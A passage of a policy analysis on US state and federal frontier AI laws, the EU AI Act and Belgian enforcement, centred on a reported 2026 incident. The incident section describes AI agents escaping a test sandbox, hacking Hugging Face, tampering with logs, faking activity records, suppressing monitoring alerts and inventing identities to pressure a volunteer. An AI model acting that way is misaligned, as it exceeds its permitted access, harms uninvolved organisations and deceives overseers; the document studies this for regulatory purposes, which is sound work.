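The veto of SB 1047 delayed California by a year, and the state lost the bill's duty of care and shutdown requirement. This fits Fu and Phillips-Robins's 2025 observation that broad state bills had lost momentum and the surviving frontier bills dealt mainly with transparency. Governors were an important reason for this shift. State bills also face vetoes, and in California and Colorado the resistance came from a governor of the same party as the legislature.

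New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The version that Fu and Phillips-Robins described that September would have banned developers from releasing a model in the state if it posed an "unreasonable" risk of a deadly or costly incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously, with Republican votes. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Illinois bill as building on the California and New York laws and adding an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies.

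The table compares the three laws with the first major federal draft. Its details come from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members come from industry, academia and civic groups.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
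| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors every six months |
| Filings on ownership with the government | No | Yes | Yes | No |

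Later states therefore copied California's structure and kept nearly the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk, but they shortened the deadline, raised the fines and, in Illinois, added the audit. In 2026 Virginia directed a state commission to study licensed private auditors. State laws on frontier safety, at least, have not become the fifty conflicting rulebooks that companies warned about.

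### Five attempts to override them

The first attempt was part of the Republican budget bill of 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years, while exempting laws that make it easier for AI companies to operate. No federal rule existed to replace the blocked laws, so the ban would have created the regulatory gap that Scharpf worried about in common markets.

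Because this was a budget bill, opponents could not filibuster it. The Senate's drafters made the ban a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money so that it would qualify for the bill. Republican votes alone could then have passed the ban, but its supporters could not find enough of them. Some Republican senators wanted to protect laws in their own states, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of musicians. A compromise that shortened the ban to five years fell apart, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the ban, also voted to remove it once he had lost. The ban failed even though this was the easiest route through Congress that its supporters were ever likely to get.

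Later that year Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it often carries provisions that could not pass alone, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left preemption out of the final text.

President Trump then tried to override state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The order also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children.

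The order seems to have had little effect on the legislatures. According to ABC News, the Future of Privacy Forum counted more state AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans, and the sponsor of the Illinois bill dismissed the threat. The Justice Department did intervene in a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act, but somebody else had brought the case, which probably explains why ABC News could still report in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court or withholding money. Colorado's retreat is weak evidence that the pressure worked, since Polis had wanted changes long before the order.

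In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework that urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with its approach, and to legislate on children, intellectual property and free speech. By asking Congress to act, the White House seemed to concede that the order was not enough.

By then Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had been looking for a Democratic partner on a bill that would override state laws. The Institute for Law & AI writes that he searched for months before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

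The draft would give Democrats licensed auditors and federal safety duties modelled closely on the state laws. In return, Republicans would get a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain in force, as would general laws that also apply to AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the three frontier laws to be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

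The line between development and use would have been hard to draw. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a state law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but one that in effect required changes to how a company trains or tests the underlying model might not have. Courts would have had to decide case by case, perhaps for most of the three years.

The draft drew harsh criticism from prominent members of both parties. Its sponsors reworked it and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with three co-sponsors from each party including themselves. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties in three tiers, according to how much a company earns and spends on AI:

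- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed independent verifier would assess the company's safety work continuously, with access to unredacted records. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

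The secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets and does not mention a three-year limit.

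The bill went to committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor either. At the end of that month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one about electricity costs.

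### One federal standard or several state ones

Supporters of a single standard have a good economic argument. Fu and Phillips-Robins start from the principle that the most local government able to manage a problem should handle it, provided it also bears the consequences of its choices. A state bears most of the consequences when it regulates AI in its own police force or schools, but not when it regulates how a company trains a model, because the company trains the model once, at great expense, and then sells it everywhere. If California makes training slower or more expensive, users in Ohio are affected too, and they cannot vote in California. Republican supporters of the 2025 ban made the same point in political terms when they objected to California and New York deciding the nation's AI policy, and President Trump has added that cluttered rules would help China.

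The need for expertise also favors federal regulation. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists to judge medicines, which no state could match, and Congress gave reactor safety to a federal commission for similar reasons. People who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce, and the federal government already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department to do this work. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, although they concluded in 2025 that overriding state laws across the board was probably unnecessary.

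There is much less evidence that state laws are already doing damage. In 2024, according to New York University figures cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, 41 states passed 107 laws about AI. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, 17 restricted or required labels on AI in political advertising, and many others only set up advisory bodies or research programmes. Few of these laws apply to a developer's training run. The three frontier laws do, but a company can comply with all of them at once. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are at stake, it meets all three deadlines. Dealing with three governments costs money, but probably not enough to matter to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in a press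 release from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. That description of frontier law is premature in 2026, though it could become accurate if states add contradictory duties.

History offers some support to both sides. Congress created a single aviation authority in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, which is a strong case for uniformity. But aircraft share the same sky and have to make compatible moves within seconds, whereas two disclosure laws can apply to one company without conflicting. Car emissions are a closer comparison. California issued the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers resisted national standards until New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules. Congress overrode the states in 1967 but let California seek permission to set stricter limits, and the industry was able to operate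 under two standards.

The main argument for state action is that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the states a backstop for holding technology companies to account and said that the June draft would turn the present floor into a ceiling. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for binding federal standards that states could exceed. The near-unanimous vote in Illinois shows that a law Congress found too contentious to bring to a vote could be uncontroversial in a state legislature. State attorneys general can also sue, as California did when it took OpenAI to court in November over the break-in by the company's agents.

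Several governments may also catch problems that one would miss, if their rules differ in useful ways. One small example is the definition of a "critical safety incident." The June draft did not require actual harm, so it would have covered some near misses that the state laws do not. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which the state laws include and the FRONTIER Act restored in July. With the June text and the state laws both in force, each would have covered incidents the other missed. Had the June text replaced the state laws, developers would have had no duty to report this kind of deception while the override lasted.

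The benefit of redundancy shrinks as states copy one another. New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions, so all three laws will probably miss a danger that falls outside them. The laws also rely heavily on what developers choose to write in their own frameworks, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. In Landau's terms, the states have built duplicates of one part. Similar laws are cheaper for companies to comply with than varied ones, but they are a weaker safeguard. The arguments for uniformity and redundancy conflict, and the three frontier laws have ended up closer to uniformity without any action by Congress.

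Under their AI laws, states can punish a company that breaks its promises or hides an incident, but only the federal bills that Congress failed to pass include the authority to order a developer to quickly stop using a dangerous model nationwide. The lack of a federal law should therefore worry people who fear a sudden catastrophe more than those who fear slow, ordinary harms.

### Why both kinds of bill failed

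The federal proposals differ on two questions: whether developers should have federal safety duties, and whether Congress should override state laws.

| | State laws stay | Congress overrides some state laws |
|---|---|---|
| **No federal safety duties** | The status quo | Budget-bill ban (2025) |
| **Federal safety duties** | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act (late 2026) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026), FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |

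Those who most want safety rules generally want to keep the state laws too, while the White House wanted to override them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies. An override alone could not pass the Senate, where even some Republicans defended their states' laws, and a safety law alone would have needed Republican leaders to schedule it, 60 senators to vote for it and the president to sign it. That left a package of the two, in the lower right of the table, which could pass only if both camps valued what they gained above what they gave up, and too many on both sides apparently did not. The FRONTIER Act contained both the federal safety law and the override, so both stalled when one House committee held up the bill.

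President Trump wanted to override state AI laws, so his veto power was an obstacle only to federal safety legislation. The Senate protected the states, as did the default rule that state laws stand unless federal law overrides them. When federal lawmakers could not agree, California, New York and Illinois could keep regulating AI.

The state laws may also have changed the bargaining over federal preemption. In 2025 the advocates of preemption offered nothing in return for it. A year later they offered audits, incident reports and fines, and by December 2026 none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal rules have tended to come when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. Each new state law makes the status quo less attractive to the companies and more attractive to those who want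 regulation, who can then hold out for better terms. But the summer's AI incidents and the elections happened over the same period, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the state laws.

The executive branch has acted while Congress was stuck, as Tsebelis would expect. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. By December the administration had gone well beyond that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes a licensing bill as in effect writing the administration's current approach into law. The Institute for Law & AI objects to relying on legal powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. A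 president can also drop such a policy as easily as he adopted it.

### After the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites an Associated Press count showing that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. Congress will probably not override state AI laws for the next two years, at least not in any form that offers little in return. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, reached the same conclusion the next morning.

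Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor from January, which removes one obstacle to a safety law, but the filibuster and the presidential veto remain. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought the party might end up with 56 Senate seats, in which case it would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. It would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, even if it also had 261 House seats, Hashim's upper estimate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) concludes that only light regulation can survive the president's veto. Hashim instead expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, because Republicans have less reason to follow President Trump and companies have begun to soften their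 opposition. Both forecasters have a preferred outcome, but they agree that the president is the most important veto player.

Three bills under consideration in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who checks the models and what happens before a release.

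The revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

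The SAFE AI Act is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, joined without getting an override of state laws. In a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy praised the bill because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Her position suggests that a Republican can want both federal rules and state freedom, although one representative's view is weak evidence of how four senators would vote.

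None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form, because pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

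## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: responses in California, Washington and Brussels

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced that AI agents had escaped from an isolated environment where it was testing their hacking skills. Without being told to leave, they had gone on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. It is also a rare chance to study directly how several authorities respond to one AI incident, rather than by analogy with pandemics or farm subsidies.

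Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit. According to Covino and colleagues, OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. The table counts from OpenAI's announcement because that is when the public first learned whose agents were responsible.

| Days after disclosure | Date | Place | Step |
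|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 July | Washington | White House says it is monitoring the case; House members propose a shutdown bill and an audit bill |
| 10 | 31 July | Washington | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 12 | 2 August | Brussels | The EU's AI Office gains the power to enforce its rules on AI models |
| 20 | 10 August | California | State officials tell a hearing that the incident fell below the reporting threshold |
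| 36 at most | by 26 August | Brussels | The European Commission sends information requests to more than 30 AI companies |
| 85 | 14 October | Brussels | The EU's technology chief says enforcement has started; the press names OpenAI and Anthropic as targets |
| 118 | 16 November | California | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

None of these steps stopped the agents. The attack had ended eight days before OpenAI announced it. In a later update to its notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the more powerful of the two models it named, an internal research prototype. The authorities' options in the following weeks depended mainly on the laws they already had. The EU's new powers took effect on day 12 because legislators had fixed the date two years earlier.

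### California's reporting duty and the attorney general's suit

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

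The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody, so the loss-of-control category did not apply.

The remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written by two lawyers within days of the announcement, argues that the evaluation exception probably did not protect OpenAI, because the company had designed its test to measure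 hacking and had not been trying to provoke an attack on a real business. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording of the law.

They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to meet was the increased risk of catastrophe, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. They concluded that a report was arguably not mandatory.

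Some of the missing evidence came out on 26 August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs and, according to Mission Local, had faked parts of the record of their own activity. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI. But Snow had testified 16 days earlier, and a 15-day deadline running from OpenAI's discovery of the escape would have expired on 2 or 3 August. Only OpenAI could have judged in time whether the agents had deceived it, and the law leaves that judgement to the developer. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require someone to establish the facts before an incident report is due, because the report is supposed to supply them.

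SB 53 has another reporting channel that might have revealed the problem earlier. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that large developers must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Members of the public can file incident reports through the same confidential portal. Neither route helps much if the developer makes no assessment and outsiders don't know what happened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable duty of public disclosure applied to the company whose models did the hacking.

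California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had powers that did not depend on SB 53. He opened an investigation after the break-in (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026), the suit mainly alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety deceived the public. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

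OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations, which gives the reply some force, though more as an objection to suing only OpenAI than to suing at all.

The suit shows that general law can reach conduct that a specialised statute does not cover. If Bonta wins, a court order against a company based in San Francisco would in practice change how it develops models for everyone, giving California something close to the nationwide authority that state AI laws lack. But he took almost four months to file, and a contested case of this kind can take years.

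### The claim that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because the state would have had several ways to trigger the law. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, so he had a political incentive to make this claim.

On reporting, the text of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, largely supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident. The definition included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and it didn't require that anyone be hurt. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that condition, as it could dispute the similar one in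 SB 53. Still, an escape followed by an attack on another company fits the wording of SB 1047 much better than that of SB 53.

A report would not have changed much in July, however. The 72-hour deadline, counted from 18 or 19 July, would have fallen on 21 or 22 July, and OpenAI made its announcement on the 21st anyway. The duty might have mattered more for two episodes in May that became public only in September.

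It is more doubtful that the bill would have prevented the break-in. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, but OpenAI did not notice the escape until about nine days after it began, when Hugging Face had already ended the attack, so a shutdown switch would not have helped. The requirement for annual outside audits is a stronger reason to think the bill might have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own technical review found several missed signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. An auditor might have asked about them, though the bill's first audits were not due until 2026 and one might not have taken place by July.

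Newsom's office answered that critics were ignoring SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That defends his record on AI legislation but doesn't address whether the break-in was reportable. Widening the definition would take a new bill, which the governor's office could again negotiate down. OpenAI's opposition is now less of an obstacle, because its leaders, who opposed SB 1047, publicly support a stronger SB 53. The break-in gives little support to Newsom's original objection that a law aimed at the largest models would give false security, since the models involved were among the most capable in existence, although one incident can't show that smaller models are safe.

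Members of Congress also played a part in the veto. Eight of California's representatives wrote to Newsom in 2024 opposing the bill and calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna said it was better to regulate at the federal level. Two years after the letter, Congress had still not filled the gap that these members had discouraged California from filling.

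This is the closest the case comes to showing that a veto delayed a response. Legislators had identified the danger and passed a measure, and one identifiable person blocked it. But the case lacks a comparison with a less divided government that had adopted the same measure and handled a similar incident better.

### Washington's two-day bills and voluntary order

No federal law required OpenAI to report anything. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on 23 July. The same day a White House official told reporters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation.

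Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills from that day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", when the model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits, evidently in the FRONTIER Act.

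Two days is very fast, but the audit bill had been in preparation since the spring. Legislators can also introduce a bill on their own, but they need others' consent to pass it, and neither bill became law. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had likewise suggested before the announcement that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. The incident drew attention to existing proposals but did not remove the vetoes that had held them up. No political truce like that of spring 2020 has followed so far.

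In Congress, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 31 July to request a briefing. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the attack as it happened. Such letters are not legally binding. Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from the company "to little avail".

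The executive branch preferred cooperation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference in early August that the administration had tried to keep its executive order on AI from being regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026). Covino and colleagues recommend clarifying that the order's voluntary reviews also apply when a developer first uses a model internally. Without that change, the order would do little in a case like this one, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that took part in the attack.

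Expertise was a problem too. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lost its third director in six months, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The White House later set up a task force on AI security. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found no sign that the task force included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which the Kill Switch Act would put in charge of emergency shutdowns.

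Only by December, with its deadline for outside audits, had the White House moved from cooperation towards pressure.

### The AI Act and the research exemption

European law came closer to covering the incident. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It has no threshold like California's 50 casualties or a billion dollars,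 so a damaging intrusion into one company could qualify. This breadth makes the definition vague, and DLA Piper reports wide criticism from industry that key terms are not clearly defined.

OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, although California's emergency officials considered the incident too minor to require a report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

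The duty to report had applied for almost a year, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August. Before then it relied on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that even access to a new model depended on the company offering it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told the European Parliament that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports her answer and the number of officials then working on AI safety, which was 40. That is a larger specialist staff than most national regulators have, but a small one for supervising every frontier developer in the world.

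Two days before the new powers began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By 26 August the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. The letters were its first regulatory move under the act, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

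In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations in separate incidents. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Press accounts leave unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, though she named no companies.

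The legal dispute is over when the act begins to apply to a model. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say the AI Office therefore has no authority over the laboratories' testing. The exemption fits the prototype well, since OpenAI describes it as internal and never intended for release. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, less well if that model was already on sale, as OpenAI's contrast between it and the "pre-release" one suggests. The act also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a test that reaches another company's servers counts as real-world testing. The Commission could argue that it does, and OpenAI could answer that an accident is not a test.

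A ruling for the laboratories would leave a large gap in the act. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers are usually the first to use their own most capable models, and that they sometimes switch off safeguards to measure what the models can do, as OpenAI did for this test. The AI Office could then be unable to supervise the riskiest stage in a model's life.

Some incidents may already be going unreported because of the act's wording. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about two other episodes. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless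 tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That is plausible, but such a reading isn't necessarily wrong, since the law does not make clear how grave an incident must be.

### Where the authorities got their information

| Incident | Who made it public | Formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
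|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| German-language website, May | Reuters, in early September | No |
| RubyGems, May | Independent security researchers, on 11 September | No |

No government appears in the middle column. Redundancy did help, but it came from private parties, namely a victim with a good security team, a news agency and some curious researchers. If Hugging Face had monitored its own servers less well, the first warning might have come later or not at all. OpenAI found the escape independently, but only after the attack was over.

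After the break-in became public, the authorities had little information except what came from OpenAI. The company commissioned METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI models, to write an outside assessment. According to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), describes 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope for this incident".

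Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it could not establish what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, which matters most to a regulator deciding whether the company was negligent. Even Bonta's complaint relies on the company's publications, citing an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. A lawsuit may eventually reveal more, since courts can order a defendant to hand over documents.

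The authorities were therefore much less independent of one another than a list of them suggests. Each could act without the others, as Landau's argument for redundancy requires, but most of their evidence came from the same source. Several of their rules also had similar gaps. California excludes some behaviour in evaluations and mostly waits for physical harm, the federal order covers models before a planned release, and the AI Act exempts development before a model reaches the market. The New York and Illinois laws would not have helped, because they share California's definition of a critical safety incident.

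The EU's broader definition still made some difference, because it led to one report that American law did not clearly require. That report is of limited help to officials in California if they cannot see it. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, while some American state laws restrict sharing what developers tell the state about internal use.

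Britain offers the best example of a public body gathering its own evidence. In August its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The institute counted 19 cases. In the worst, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

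The institute did not have to wait for a company to decide that these events were serious enough to report. But its own tests had also put outsiders at risk, so each additional authority that runs such tests adds a place from which agents might escape. The institute could examine only the models it had, and in July no American or European authority had a legal right to inspect the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face.

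## Belgium: enforcing the EU AI Act in a federal state

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models across the whole bloc. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, such as those on software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, but Belgium still had not done so in early December 2026. Its ministers must have known about the deadline, because Belgium chaired the Council of the EU when the member states adopted the act in May 2024.

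Most unitary states missed the deadline too, so federalism alone may not explain why Belgium did. It is still a plausible cause, because Belgium divides power between a federal government and six regions and communities, and its constitution gives minorities several ways to hold up a decision.

### Governments of equal rank

Belgium's three regions, Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels-Capital, handle matters tied to territory, such as economic policy, job placement and the environment. Its three communities, Flemish, French and German-speaking, handle matters tied to language, above all education, culture and broadcasting. Flanders has merged its regional and community institutions, so the six entities have five parliaments. In Brussels, separate language commissions also hold some powers. The federal government keeps justice, defence, most of social security and most of the rules on products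 and companies.

Federal laws and the decrees of the regions and communities rank equally (Brussels legislation ranks slightly lower), so the Belgian federal parliament cannot override a Flemish decree the way the US Congress can preempt a state law. Most powers are also exclusive, so each subject belongs to only one level. If a parliament legislates on a subject that belongs to another, the Constitutional Court can annul the law.

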